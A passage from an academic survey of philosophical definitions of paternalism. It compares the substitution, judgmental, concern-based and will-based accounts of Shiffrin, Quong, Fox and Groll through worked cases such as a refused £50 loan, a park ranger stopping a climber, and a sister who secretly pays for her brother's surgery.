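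Replacing the moral right with a legal one would make the matter factual, but a doctor who hides a diagnosis would then interfere with her patient in one country and not in another, even though she does the same thing for the same reason. A more promising substitute is information that B would want if he knew that A had it. What B would want is a question of psychology, though often a difficult one. This substitute would also count some silences that Dworkin's wording leaves out. If a man would want to hear what his friends think of his fiancée, and they keep quiet to spare him, he probably has no right to their opinion. It still doesn't seem wrong to call their silence paternalistic, so the definition may not need the word "right".

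Even if the substitute fails, the problem for Dworkin's definition is limited. Deciding that a patient has a right to his diagnosis is a moral judgment, but two people who agree on it could still disagree about whether the doctor was wrong to withhold the diagnosis on the night before the wedding of the patient's daughter. Bullock asks that a definition not settle whether paternalism is permissible, and Dworkin's meets that demand even though it contains a moral term. It becomes hard to use only when people disagree about whether the patient has the right.

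The own-good condition doesn't raise the same problem, even though what is good for B is a question of value, because Archard and Dworkin both ask what A *believes* will be good for B. An observer can report that a minister believes abstinence is good for people without sharing that belief.

### Why paternalism should give us pause

Fox agrees with Bullock that a definition can't settle whether paternalism is permissible, but he thinks a good account should give us a prima facie reason to stop and think seriously about whether a paternalistic act is justified. By "prima facie" he means that the reason may disappear on inspection. For example, Fox thinks someone who locks away a gloomy friend's brandy and firearms has cause to hesitate beforehand, but that it would be odd for them to feel remorse afterwards, as though they had done a real wrong that was outweighed. Cholbi similarly says that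 an act's paternalistic character should give us moral pause, and that it would be remarkable if this alone made an act impermissible even when it did enormous good.

Gert and Culver's definition easily meets Fox's demand, since breaking a moral rule ought to make a person hesitate. A neutral definition has more trouble meeting it. Bullock says that hers captures a conflict between interfering with someone's choices and treating that person benevolently, and that this conflict explains why paternalism matters. But the two conflict only if something counts against interfering, and a neutral definition doesn't specify what that is.

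Pope's *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* reports that John Kleinig likens "paternalism" to "killing". We can call something a killing without judging it, and there are killings that nobody condemns. We have the word because the difference between life and death is important enough to mark, and so a killing always raises a moral question. But the definition of killing doesn't need to explain why death matters. Similarly, a definition of paternalism could identify which acts are paternalistic and leave a theory of autonomy to explain why they raise a moral question.

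I find this convincing as a description of what definitions are for, but the two words differ in an important way. Every killing ends a life, while a diminished choice can be as trivial as not being able to find the biscuit tin. If a neutral definition counts the grandmother's act as paternalistic, then learning that an act is paternalistic gives us very little reason to stop and think, and Fox could fairly complain. The definition could exclude her by requiring that B lose something of consequence, which would stay factual if it meant something B himself cares about. But this might not exclude her after all, because her grandson may care a good deal that she hid the biscuits from him, a grown man, as if he were six.

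## Paternalism as putting one's own judgment in place of another's

The grandson could complain about the hidden biscuits without claiming a right to them or accusing his grandmother of breaking any rule. He could say that whether he ate biscuits was up to him, and that she took over the decision because she thought she would make it better than he would. Shiffrin builds her definition around complaints of this kind in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), which defends courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts.

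On her substitution account, A behaves paternalistically towards B, by an act or an omission, when A's behaviour

1. aims to have, or to avoid, an effect on B or on B's sphere of legitimate agency;
2. involves putting A's judgment or agency in place of B's;
3. is directed at B's own interests, or at other matters that are legitimately under B's control; and
4. rests on A's view that A's judgment or agency in these matters is, or is likely to be, superior to B's in some respect.

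### How the definition works

To act paternalistically toward B, A must aim to affect B or B's affairs, so side effects don't count. Malcolm buys up the cigarettes to affect what Angus does, but a heavy smoker who buys the same cartons for himself isn't trying to affect Angus, so he isn't acting paternalistically. A can also aim to prevent an effect, as when a host leaves the second bottle unopened so that a guest won't drink too much.

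"Substitution" is harder to pin down. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, contrasts it with what happens when an ice hockey team changes players. The new player simply comes on after the old one and takes nothing that belonged to him. But if A substitutes her judgment for B's, she puts it where it doesn't belong. B need not have judged anything first. And if B's view of her own affairs prevails over A's, nobody says that B has substituted her judgment for A's. (Groll is discussing Dworkin, who once used the same phrase, but the point applies at least as well to Shiffrin.)

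So A can act paternalistically without opposing anything B wants. In Begon's example, a doctor worries that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery, so she operates before he wakes up. He might well have agreed, but she decided for him because she didn't trust him to choose rightly. If she had waited and argued with him, she would have left the decision to him, and Shiffrin would not call that paternalistic.

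The definition has no consent condition, but it probably doesn't need one. If B asks a friend to choose a pension for her, the friend who does so carries out B's decision rather than replacing it.

A only has to believe that she is likely to do better than B in some respect, not that B is incompetent, so she can admire B enormously and still be paternalistic about B's driving. Fox points out that such a belief can't by itself move anyone to act. A sailor who believes that the Earth is round will use that belief to plan a route only if he wants to go somewhere. Similarly, A's belief that B is bad with money will lead A to intervene only if A also wants something, whether B's good or something else. Shiffrin's definition leaves open what A wants.

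Groll imagines a ten-year-old who wants to hear a very loud band without earplugs, and whose father won't let her go because he is worried about her hearing. Shiffrin denies that this is paternalism, because on her view someone acts paternalistically only by treating a *competent adult* like a child. Gert and Culver, by contrast, hold that parents can be paternalistic towards a ten-year-old who is sure he knows best. Shiffrin admits that her view will seem very counter-intuitive to people who regard the treatment of children as the standard case of justified paternalism. But her conclusion about the father follows from Groll's reading of substitution, because if the decision about the concert is his to make, he isn't putting his judgment where it doesn't belong.

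### Acting paternalistically without taking away liberty

In one of Shiffrin's cases, B has agreed that she wants to stop smoking, and A hides her cigarettes without her permission. A and B agree about what is good for B. Begon, following the philosopher George Tsai, describes A as trusting B's judgment but distrusting her will. Shiffrin's definition covers the case more easily than Archard's because it includes agency as well as judgment, and A has taken over the job of keeping B away from cigarettes.

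An interference account would also count hiding B's cigarettes as paternalistic, because they belong to B. But Shiffrin does not require that A restrict B's liberty or violate any of her rights, so she can also include the friend who won't help with the shelves, the wife who hides her own sleeping pills, and the father who leaves one child's inheritance in a sibling's hands. Each acts on a matter that closely concerns B's interests, out of distrust for how B would handle it. Shiffrin's account doesn't depend on who owned the pills, or on whether the child can lose an inheritance he never had.

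Shiffrin even thinks that A can be paternalistic by giving B *more* options. Someone might ask not to have an option because she finds having many options overwhelming, or because she is afraid of giving in to temptation. Suppose a woman who is trying to save money asks her bank not to offer her an overdraft. The manager arranges one anyway because he thinks resisting it would be good for her character. She is free to ignore it, but he has overruled her decision about how to manage her own weaknesses.

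A defender of the interference account could reply that the manager interferes with her autonomy, even if he adds to her liberty. That seems fair, but his act then counts as interference because he overrules her on something that was hers to decide, which is very close to Shiffrin's definition.

Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* quotes with approval a harder case from Peter de Marneffe. A government offers gay and lesbian people free, voluntary psychotherapy to help them change their sexual orientation, because it thinks they would be happier. Cornell finds the policy clearly paternalistic, and many of the people it is aimed at would surely agree. It is less clear that the government has substituted its judgment for theirs. The bank manager overruled a decision the woman had made, whereas these people can still decide for themselves after the offer. Shiffrin could say that the government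 substitutes its judgment simply by presuming to judge a question that isn't its business. But then it is hard to say why unwanted advice isn't paternalistic too.

### Acting paternalistically for somebody else's sake

Shiffrin, like a fair number of others, does not require a loss of liberty for an act to be paternalistic. Almost everyone else keeps the own-good condition, that A must be trying to do B some good, but Shiffrin requires only that the matter be B's to control. She offers two cases to support this.

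In the first case, a park ranger stops a climber from attempting a difficult route out of concern for her husband, who would be grief-stricken if she fell, and not for the climber herself. In the second, someone at a conference is asking a question badly, and another participant interrupts to ask it herself because she thinks she can put it more eloquently. The interrupter needn't be thinking of anybody's welfare. Shiffrin stipulates that the questioner is still entitled to the floor and hasn't, for instance, gone on for too long.

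She argues that the climber and the questioner suffer the same insult as the victims of more familiar paternalism. If the ranger had stopped the climber for her own sake, the climber could have told him that it was for her to decide which risks to take. She can say the same when he stops her for her husband's sake, since how much weight to give her husband's fears is also for her to decide (or for the two of them). It would be strange if the ranger's act were paternalistic only when he was worried about the climber herself.

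On this account, protecting other people is not always paternalistic. If the ranger closes the route because climbers keep knocking rocks onto a footpath, he is acting on a matter that isn't the climber's to decide.

Begon reports that few people share Shiffrin's intuitions about the two cases. Fox agrees that the interrupter insults the questioner, but he thinks it odd to call her paternalistic. Paternalism is supposed to involve treating an adult like a child, and people normally care about children. Someone who pushes the questioner aside as a mere obstacle isn't treating him like a child.

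Shiffrin can answer that parents don't always act for their children's sake. A mother who finishes her son's long story about school because the guests are getting bored is treating him as a child. If she did the same to her husband, he would have good reason to feel that she was treating him as one too. This seems to show that care isn't essential to the comparison with childhood. It doesn't show that "paternalistic" is the right word for the interruption, which many people would sooner call rude, but Shiffrin cares more about B's complaint than about usage.

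Fox doubts that this complaint is special to paternalism. A burglar also treats his victim as someone whose rights don't matter, and in Fox's view the insult is basically the same. Shiffrin can fairly reply that the burglar doesn't think he is a better judge than his victim of what should be done with her property. He ignores her authority over it without doubting that she is fit to exercise it. Fox would say that the doubt adds nothing to the insult, because nobody has a moral right to other people's good opinion of their abilities. Even if he is right, the burglar is still not a paternalist on Shiffrin's definition, so paternalism remains distinct from disrespect in general.

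### When social workers take children into care

In Fox's other, more troublesome counterexample, social workers take children from a struggling household into care, mainly out of concern for the children's welfare. But raising children is ordinarily within the parents' legitimate domain, and the social workers have concluded that the parents are doing it badly and have taken over. Fox says that Shiffrin must therefore call this paternalism towards the parents. He grants that the intervention insults the parents, but he doesn't think it at all obvious that anyone has treated them paternalistically.

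Shiffrin's natural answer is that parents who neglect their children badly enough no longer have authority over how those children live. Fox himself says that sufficiently bad parents forfeit the right to make these decisions. If they have, the matter isn't under their control, so the social workers have not substituted their own judgment for the parents' in Shiffrin's sense.

This gets rid of the counterexample but creates another problem. Suppose the social workers have made a mistake, and the parents, though disorganised, are adequate. Then the decision was still the parents' to make, and the removal *was* paternalistic. So we can't tell whether the social workers acted paternalistically until we know whether the parents had lost their authority, and that is most of what we need to know to decide whether the removal was justified. Anyone who defends the removal on the ground that the parents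 had forfeited their rights must deny that it was paternalistic. This is the kind of definitional stop that Dworkin warned against.

Shiffrin could instead accept that the social workers act paternalistically in both situations, but say they are plainly right to do so when the neglect is serious. Calling an act paternalistic would then not settle whether it is wrong. But the domain in her definition would have to be the one parents *ordinarily* have, whether or not these particular parents have forfeited it, and it is not clear that the word "legitimately" allows this.

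Her account of what happens to parents is more attractive in less dramatic cases than Fox's example suggests. Suppose a school inspects packed lunches and replaces the crisps with an apple. The teachers act for the children's sake, but a mother might naturally complain that the school was treating *her* like a child, and it would be pedantic to reply that only her son was entitled to make that complaint.

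### Which matters are B's to decide?

All these answers depend on where B's legitimate domain ends, and Begon notes that Shiffrin gives no account of how to tell. Against Shiffrin, de Marneffe objects that governments constantly substitute their judgment for their citizens', as when they set speed limits, yet hardly anybody thinks speed limits are paternalistic for that reason. Shiffrin can reply that drivers have no authority to decide how fast to go on a public road, where they might kill someone. That is plausible, but it also relies on a boundary she hasn't explained how to draw.

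Shiffrin can't simply use Mill's boundary, which gives each person sovereignty over the part of his conduct that concerns only himself. Groll mentions the familiar worry that hardly any conduct concerns only one person. Shiffrin has a further problem because she deliberately includes in a person's domain things that concern others, such as a climb that terrifies a husband or a question that a whole audience wants answered.

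She acknowledges that a full account of paternalism would need to explain autonomy rights, meaning what a person has authority over "just in virtue of being an agent". This fits the climber's risks fairly well but the conference less well, since nobody has the floor simply by being an agent. The questioner has it because the chair called on him and conferences have conventions about questions.

Groll is puzzled that Shiffrin doesn't go further and say that paternalism always violates a right. If a matter is B's to control, he thinks it natural to say that B has a claim against anyone who tries to substitute their judgment for B's. Shiffrin denies this, because A may act within her own rights and still be moved only by disrespect for B's agency. The example of the friend who refuses to help with the shelves gives Shiffrin some support. The friend would have done nothing wrong if she had refused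 because she was tired. If her actual refusal violates a right, it must be a right not to be refused help for certain reasons, and it is far from obvious that anyone has such a right.

How serious the gap is depends on what we want from the definition. We can call something theft without having a theory of property, and people who disagree about property still agree about most thefts. A matter can also qualify by being one of B's own interests, so the helmet law looks paternalistic on Shiffrin's account without much argument about domains. Begon treats a refusal to lend money to a heroin user similarly, saying that what the user does to his own body is his to control. Groll suspects that the rival accounts have the same problem, because it is hard to say what interferes with B's liberty or limits her autonomy without some idea of which decisions are properly hers.

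The gap is a more serious problem in the cases where Shiffrin's definition differs from all the others. Fox says that a questioner who goes on interminably loses his right to the floor. If so, interrupting him for the same reason and in the same condescending tone is paternalistic in the first minute of the question but not in the tenth, and exactly when it stops being paternalistic depends on how patient the chair is.

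## Quong's account: acting on a negative judgment of someone's competence

On Jonathan Quong's definition, it doesn't matter whether the questioner still has a right to the floor, because the definition mentions neither rights nor domains. It concerns only what A is trying to do for B and what A thinks of B's abilities. Quong gives it in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), a book that argues against using the state to promote particular ideas of a good life. On his judgmental account, A acts paternalistically towards B when

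1. A tries to improve B's welfare, happiness, interests, values or the like in some particular decision or situation that B faces; and
2. A does this because of a negative judgment about B's ability to decide rightly, or to handle the situation in a way that serves those ends, supposing that B has the relevant information.

Quong restores the own-good condition, which Shiffrin had dropped, so on his account the park ranger who stops a climber for her husband's sake isn't a paternalist. He also replaces the interference condition with a judgment condition.

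The judgment has to concern one of three abilities, which Begon lists as practical reasoning, willpower and the management of emotion. The familiar cases each involve one of these. The father who leaves one child's inheritance with a sibling doubts the child's practical reasoning, Malcolm doubts Angus's willpower, and the wife who hides her sleeping pills thinks her husband can't manage his despair. A daughter who carries a wardrobe upstairs for her father because of his bad back isn't being paternalistic, because she has judged only his physical ability.

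According to Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, Quong means that A treats B as a child in the specific sense that A looks after B's interests because A believes that B can't do so in this situation. A needn't think badly of B in general. The two conditions also apply when B is a child. A mother who makes her toddler wear a coat meets both, so Quong avoids Shiffrin's unpopular conclusion that parents don't act paternalistically towards young children.

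### Incentives and subsidies

Quong wants his definition to cover non-coercive acts because his opponents, the liberal perfectionists, don't propose coercion. They think the state should support worthwhile activities, often by subsidising them.

Quong gives the example of a man who has a conference paper to finish. His girlfriend offers to take him to his favourite restaurant if he finishes it today, because she expects that otherwise he will give in and watch football. She has only added to his options, but Quong calls her offer paternalistic because it rests on a low opinion of his willpower. Quong says the same of a subsidy for the arts if the argument for it is that people left to themselves would spend their money on something worse.

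A state can also subsidise something without thinking badly of anyone's choices. Some things benefit people whether or not they have paid, so the market supplies too little of these public goods even when everybody chooses rationally. Billingham takes from Matthew Kramer the example of a free festival meant to create fellowship among citizens. Kramer thinks this fellowship would not arise if they had to buy tickets and met as fellow customers. Funding the festival for that purpose isn't paternalistic, but it would be if the organisers' reason were that too few people would otherwise go to something that would do them good.

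Kramer also objects that subsidies have nothing to do with people's capacities. The man is capable of finishing his paper, and the offer of dinner works only because he can reason about what he wants. Kramer would say that the man's girlfriend is catering to his dispositions, much as a shopkeeper caters to her customers' dispositions when she sets a price.

Billingham replies that what Quong calls a capacity is roughly what Kramer calls a disposition, and that the shopkeeper differs because she sets her prices for her own good. This is a fair defence of the example, but it makes the judgment condition weaker than it sounds, because A only has to expect that B won't do what is best for himself, not believe that he can't.

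### What B doesn't know

The phrase "supposing that B has the relevant information" lets Quong handle Mill's bridge case simply. An official who seizes a man because the man doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe makes no negative judgment of the man's competence. He expects that the man would turn back if he knew of the danger. So the official isn't acting paternalistically, and Quong can reach that result without saying anything special about liberty or deciding how voluntary the crossing was.

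The case is different if the official has already shouted a warning and the man has waved and walked on. If the official now seizes him because he thinks the man is a fool, the official acts paternalistically, even though his action is the same as it would have been before the warning.

The doctor who lies to her patient can't appeal to his ignorance in the same way. She is the one keeping him ignorant, and the definition concerns what she thinks he would do if he had the information. She thinks the truth would depress him and he would cope badly, which is a judgment about how he manages his emotions.

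It is less clear how the definition applies to people who could easily have learned the facts they lack. As Begon reports Quong's view, *blameless* ignorance doesn't involve a negative judgment, and she infers that blameworthy ignorance may. Suppose the man walked past three warning signs on his way to the bridge while looking at his phone. Taken literally, the definition concerns how he would choose if informed, and the official may be sure that he would choose sensibly. But reading signs is part of handling the situation, and someone who ignores three of them has arguably reasoned badly about his own safety.

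Either answer fits the wording, and the choice between them matters in other cases too. Borrowers who sign loan agreements without reading them are in much the same position as the man with the phone. If blameworthy ignorance counts, a law that protects them because they don't bother to read is paternalistic. If it doesn't count, legislators could avoid the charge of paternalism by saying that borrowers would have chosen well if they had read the agreements.

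### The £50 loan

In Quong's best example, a friend asks him for £50, and he refuses because he is afraid the friend will spend it on heroin. He is acting for the friend's good, and he doesn't trust the friend to do the same.

The friend had no claim on the money, and the refusal leaves him with as many options as he had before he asked. He would have been in the same position if Quong had refused because Quong was short of money, and nobody would call that refusal paternalistic. This is a problem for interference accounts. If refusing a loan doesn't interfere with the friend, neither refusal is paternalistic on these accounts. If it does interfere with him, the accounts need an explanation of how, since he is still just as free to buy heroin with his own money.

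Someone who thinks paternalism requires interference could reply, as with the father's will, that only the reason was paternalistic and not the act. That would do little to console the friend, who asked for a loan and learned that Quong doesn't think he can run his own life.

Quong also uses the loan against Shiffrin, who holds that paternalism must concern B's own interests or matters that are B's to control. The £50 belongs to the lender, so what happens to it is the lender's to control, not the friend's. Quong concludes that Shiffrin can't call the refusal paternalistic.

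Begon replies that the lender is trying to influence what the friend does to his own body. This seems right, and Shiffrin's shelves case has the same structure. Although the woman was free to spend her afternoon as she liked, it was up to the man whether he learned carpentry.

So the loan case is a good argument for a motive-based definition, but it doesn't favour Quong's over Shiffrin's. The two definitions differ on the ranger and interrupter cases, where A isn't trying to benefit B. Quong's fits common usage better in those cases, and it doesn't require him to say where B's domain ends.

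### B's standing as a rational chooser

Quong thinks that acting on a negative judgment is presumptively wrong because of what it implies about B's standing. He takes from John Rawls the idea that citizens are free and equal partly because each has a capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what is good for him. Rawls calls this the second moral power. When A acts paternalistically, A treats B as though B lacked this capacity, at least for the moment. A usually doesn't think he lacks it himself, so he also treats B as an inferior.

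Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, explains why Quong doesn't rely on two more familiar arguments against paternalism. Quong rejects Mill's argument that each person is the best judge of his own interests, because other people often know better. He also rejects the argument that autonomy matters more than welfare. That argument would permit A to interfere whenever B's choices might damage B's capacity for autonomy, which could include choosing to climb mountains as well as to take hard drugs. It also relies on an ideal that some reasonable people don't accept, such as those who prefer the obedience of a monastery.

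None of this is part of the definition. The two conditions describe A's aim and A's opinion of B, so an observer can identify both without deciding whether A acted wrongly. Billingham, for example, accepts the definition but argues that some of the policies it covers may be unobjectionable. He agrees with Chris Mills that Quong's account of why paternalism is wrong depends on Rawls's particular picture of citizens, and that liberals who value autonomy above all have no reason to condemn paternalism that protects it. Quong's definition is more neutral about whether paternalism is wrong than Gert and Culver's or Cholbi's.

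### Can a belief be a motive?

Fox objects to Shiffrin that a belief about B's abilities can't by itself move anyone to act. This objection looks more serious for Quong, who says explicitly that the judgment motivates A. Calling the judgment A's *reason* instead doesn't help, because Fox also finds it mysterious why one person's bad reasoning should by itself be a reason for someone else to step in.

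Quong's own-good condition seems to supply the missing desire. A wants to improve B's situation, and the negative judgment explains why A thinks B needs help with it, so together they make a complete motive. We often explain an action by citing a belief and leaving the desire unstated. For example, we can say that a firefighter ran into a burning house because she believed a child was inside, even though that belief would not have moved her unless she also wanted to save children.

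Fox considers a reading along these lines, on which A tries to improve B's interests *because* they are B's. He doubts that Quong is entitled to it, because Quong chose to put the negative judgment at the centre of the account. Without that reading, Fox thinks the definition covers people who don't care about B at all, for example a conference participant who takes over a badly asked question. She and the questioner both want the speaker to answer it, so she serves the questioner's interest by asking it properly.

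This example probably fails. If she only wants to hear the answer, she isn't *trying* to improve anything for the questioner, and his benefit is a side effect. Clumsy phrasing also isn't obviously a failure of reasoning, willpower or emotion, unless he is stumbling because he has panicked.

Fox's other example is better. He imagines an impartial utilitarian who interferes with people to maximize total happiness. If she makes a man put down his fourth drink because she thinks he can't control himself, she is trying to make him happier and acting on a negative judgment, so she meets both conditions. But she has no concern for him as an individual, and would have interfered with somebody else instead if that had added more to the total.

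Quong could agree that she is a paternalist. The drinker would hardly stop calling her one if he learned that she didn't care about him in particular. She also resembles many real officials. A civil servant who drafts a helmet law after comparing projected deaths under several policies may feel nothing for any particular rider, yet helmet laws are among the clearest examples of paternalism. Her case counts against Quong only if we already think that paternalism has to come from concern for the person.

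### Believing what the evidence shows

In a 2016 article, David Enoch objects that there is nothing wrong with the judgment itself. As Begon sets out the argument, whether someone has the relevant abilities and whether she will decide badly are factual questions, and people ought to believe what the evidence strongly supports. If the evidence strongly supports the belief that B can't handle money, A does B no wrong by believing it, even if B dislikes it.

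Fox supports this by distinguishing two kinds of respect. We owe recognition respect to everyone who has a certain status, such as that of a moral agent. Appraisal respect depends on how good someone is at something. A person who denies that Serena Williams is a great tennis player is badly mistaken but hasn't violated her rights. Fox allows an exception for people who discount the abilities of a whole group out of prejudice. A bank clerk who assumes that an old woman can't understand her own mortgage may well wrong her just by thinking so.

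A definition of paternalism can include the negative judgment even if that judgment is innocent. A speaker lies only if he believes that what he says is false. There is nothing wrong with having that belief, but we need to mention it to say what lying is. Likewise, A's low opinion of B might be what makes A's act paternalistic, even though the opinion alone would have harmed nobody. On Quong's account, A is paternalistic only if he acts on that opinion.

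Enoch's point is a stronger objection to Quong's account of why paternalism is wrong. If B really is bad with money, it isn't obvious why acting on that fact demeans him. Peter de Marneffe, whom Begon quotes, thinks such judgments need imply only that B's "rationality is imperfect", which is true of everybody. Quong could answer that respect for B's standing requires A not to act on the judgment even when it is true. Enoch similarly says that B's autonomy can give A a reason to leave the judgment out when deciding what to do. But then the wrong lies in how A uses the judgment, and it matters less whether the judgment is negative.

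### An impossible demand?

In *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing* (2015), Volberg argues that the judgmental account makes impossible demands on us, given that paternalism is prima facie wrong and that we have a duty to reduce the wrongness in the world.

The demands would be heavy, since the account covers much of ordinary life. A grandmother who stops putting out biscuits because her grandson can't resist them meets both conditions. So does a man who waits until his wife has eaten dinner to tell her about the chocolate in the cupboard. If each of these acts is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, then people who live together either do wrong or need a justification several times a day. They could hardly avoid this by thinking better of one another, because they can't choose what to believe about someone they have known for thirty years.

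Much depends on the supposed duty to reduce wrongness. Breaking a promise is also prima facie wrong, but someone who misses a promised lunch to drive a neighbour to hospital hasn't created a wrong that she had a duty to remove. If "prima facie" means that the act may turn out not to be wrong, the duty may not apply to the biscuits.

Quong can't say this as easily as others could. He insists that every paternalistic act is presumptively wrong, and his case against subsidies, which are about as gentle as the grandmother's act, depends on that claim. Someone who wants only a definition could keep his two conditions and drop the claim. Volberg's objection would then have no force, because the claim is one of its premises.

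### Help that B is glad to have

Quong's definition looks too broad because it has no consent condition. Suppose a student with an exam in a week can't stay off her phone. She asks her flatmate to lock it in his desk until Friday, and he does. He is trying to help her, and he agrees only because he knows she lacks the willpower to leave it alone. Both of Quong's conditions seem to hold, but it would be very strange to call the flatmate paternalistic. Dworkin's definition excludes him because the student consented, just as it excludes Odysseus's crew.

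Quong's best answer is probably that the student has managed her situation well by asking for help. The flatmate distrusts the willpower she will have on Wednesday evening, but he relies on the judgment she is showing now. Planning around one's own weaknesses is also an example of the capacity that Quong thinks paternalists disregard. It is reasonable to read B's ability to manage a situation as including her ability to get somebody else to manage it, though the definition doesn't say so.

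This doesn't resolve cases where someone welcomes help they didn't ask for. Suppose the student is on the phone to an airline that has lost her luggage, and she is close to tears. Her father takes the phone from her and sorts out the problem because he can see that she is about to lose control of herself. She is relieved and thanks him. On Quong's account, he has acted paternalistically whether or not she is grateful.

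Perhaps that is right. People are often grateful for paternalism, and she might thank him and still complain that he treats her as if she were twelve. Quong also claims that such an act is presumptively wrong, which is harder to believe here.

Quong could add a consent condition, but it would need careful wording. The man with the conference paper is free to turn down the dinner, and people buy subsidised opera tickets willingly. If willing acceptance were enough to cancel paternalism, Quong would lose his argument against subsidies. He would have to say that the man consents to the dinner but never consented to his girlfriend's *offering* it as a reward. The dinner would then still count as paternalistic, but the locked phone would not, because the student requested it herself. A teacher who offers an adult class a prize for finishing their homework, because he knows they will otherwise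 put it off, would also be treating them paternalistically, even if everybody enjoys the competition.

### Overriding someone whose judgment A respects

The judgment condition may also make the definition too narrow, since A can override B for B's own good without thinking that B lacks any of the three abilities. The physician who tells a widow that her husband died instantly may be an example. He may expect her to grieve as a healthy person would on hearing that her husband had drowned horribly, and lie because he doesn't want anybody to go through that. He can do this without thinking that she manages her emotions badly.

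Quong might reply that the physician has still judged her unable to cope. This reply would be plausible if he expected her to become unable to function, but not if he only expected her to suffer.

A harder case involves a man with a heart condition whose savings will cover either a private operation or his daughter's last two years at university. He is calm and well informed, and he chooses the university, although he knows that it may shorten his life. His sister thinks his reasoning is faultless, admires his choice and would make the same one in his place. But she can't bear the thought of losing him, and she manages the family's bank account, so she pays the surgeon and tells her brother when it is too late to get the money back.

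She has interfered with his decision without his consent, and she did it to keep him alive. Dworkin's definition covers this easily. Quong's apparently doesn't, since she sees nothing wrong with her brother's reasoning, willpower or emotions. (Shiffrin's definition has trouble with her too, because she doesn't think her own judgment is better than his.)

Quong could use the weak sense of "ability" that Billingham finds in him. The sister expects that her brother won't do what is best for his own health, and that might be enough to make her act paternalistic. But this isn't a *negative* judgment in any ordinary sense, because she thinks more highly of him for it. She also doesn't treat him as unable to pursue his own view of what is good, which includes his daughter's degree. If Quong counts her as a paternalist on these grounds, he can no longer explain what is wrong with her act by saying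 that it denies her brother's standing as a rational chooser.

The alternative is to say that she wronged him without acting paternalistically, just as she would have wronged him if she had spent his savings on herself. She did misuse his money, but he would surely feel differently about a sister who had spent it on a car. He could accuse either sister of taking what was his, but he could tell only the one who paid the surgeon that it was his life and that she had no business saving it against his will.

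## Accounts based on concern for the person or on the weight given to their will

The sister who pays the surgeon loves her brother and doesn't think poorly of his judgment, but she doesn't let his decision stop her. Fox's account of paternalism centers on her love, and Daniel Groll's on how she treats his decision. On either account, she can count as a paternalist without doubting her brother's abilities.

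### Acting for B's own sake

On Fox's concern account, A acts paternalistically toward B when A interferes in a decision that would ordinarily be B's to make, and does so for B's good and because A cares about B. It isn't enough that A wants something that happens to be good for B. A football manager who hides her striker's whisky so that the team will win the league promotes his health, but she doesn't do it for his sake. If she is also worried about him, Fox would say that she acts paternalistically to the degree that this worry moves her.

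Fox wavers about whether A must also think badly of B's abilities. At one point he says that a good theory should require A both to act for B's sake and to believe that B lacks some important capacity. When he restates his account near the end of the paper, he leaves the belief out. The sister counts as a paternalist only on the restated version. That version also suits his argument better, since he thinks other philosophers have overemphasized the belief.

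He thinks they did so because they were looking for an insult that only paternalists deliver. He uses the burglar to argue that no such insult exists, since every insult implies that its target doesn't matter enough to be protected from it.

One might answer that our own welfare is the most important thing we control, so someone who takes charge of it insults us more gravely than a burglar does. Fox replies that a graver insult isn't a different kind of insult, and that we could presumably find an equally grave one unrelated to paternalism. He also considers a suggestion, based on Rosa Terlazzo's work, that treating people as authorities on their own good is a distinct form of the respect we owe to everyone. He answers that withholding this respect matters because it undermines B's standing as an equal, so the insult is still the same.

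That last answer overlooks that two acts can deprive someone of the same thing and still give him different complaints. Bribing a juror and hiding evidence both deprive a defendant of a fair trial, but the defendant has a different complaint about each. The brother could likewise tell a burglar to give his money back, and tell his sister that she had no business deciding whether he lived. Fox can accept much of this, because he grants that paternalists insult people in a distinctive way and denies only that the insult itself is distinctive.

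### Care as an excuse

Fox even thinks that A's care makes the insult milder. By helping B for B's own sake, A acknowledges that B is someone who ought to be helped, which a burglar does not do. A burglar who gives the proceeds to the poor has a partial excuse, but his victim has no reason to feel less insulted, because the burglar's kindness was for other people.

Fox argues that care also makes A less blameworthy, because it is evidence of a decent character and because we all have some duty to help people who seem to be in trouble, often before we can be sure that they are. Fox imagines a father who rushes in to help a child who has become more capable than the father realises. He is overbearing, but he would be a worse father if he never risked making this mistake.

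Many people would rather be pushed around by a stranger than fussed over by a husband or wife, which seems to count against Fox. He explains this reaction as fear for the relationship, because they worry that pity has replaced respect and that they and their spouse can no longer see each other as equals. Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, deny that closeness makes paternalism less wrong, and they don't think an appeal to beneficence can show that it does. Fox can agree, since an act can be just as wrong even when the person who did it is less to blame.

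But care could be a good excuse for a paternalistic act without being part of the definition. Provocation, for example, partly excuses some killings, but an act doesn't have to be provoked to count as a killing. Fox includes care because he wants to explain why we have a separate category of paternalistic acts, and because treating someone as a child normally involves caring about them.

### Officials who have never met B

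Fox is chiefly interested in individuals, but he warns that governments can become so preoccupied with their citizens' well-being that they seek powers they don't need. The people who write paternalistic laws have mostly never met the people they are protecting, so Fox needs to explain how an official can act for a stranger's own sake.

A donor to famine relief can want people she will never meet to have enough to eat, for their own sake, and a civil servant drafting a helmet law can want motorcyclists to survive in the same way. But suppose the civil servant has the budget to enforce only one new law, and she drops the helmet law when she learns that a seatbelt law would save more lives. Like Fox's impartial utilitarian, she has no attachment to the motorcyclists in particular. If a lack of concern for individuals disqualifies the utilitarian, it seems to disqualify her as well, and many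 helmet laws would not be paternalistic. If her general goodwill is enough, the utilitarian may well have enough of it too, and Fox's condition adds little to the ordinary own-good condition.

Fox uses his condition to exclude some state policies. He notes that many states have claimed to restrict minorities "for their own good" while showing very little care for them, and he would call such policies oppressive, not paternalistic. When the claim is a pretext, anyone who accepts the own-good condition can agree with him. It is harder to agree with Fox about an official who sincerely believes that a nomadic people would live longer in houses, and who settles them by force while despising them. The official is trying to make their lives better, and "paternalistic" seems a natural word for his policy, though not the only one.

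Fox's excuse is also less suited to officials, because a ministry can spend two years on a consultation, while a passer-by may have to act before he knows whether somebody needs help. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) even counts the state's remoteness in its favour, arguing that a general law is less likely to stigmatise anyone than interference by somebody who knows them, although policymakers may still feel superior to the citizens concerned.

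### When B's will settles the matter

An account that doesn't depend on A's feelings would avoid these difficulties. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, looks instead at the role of B's will in A's deliberation. His main example is Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands the operation and refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk.

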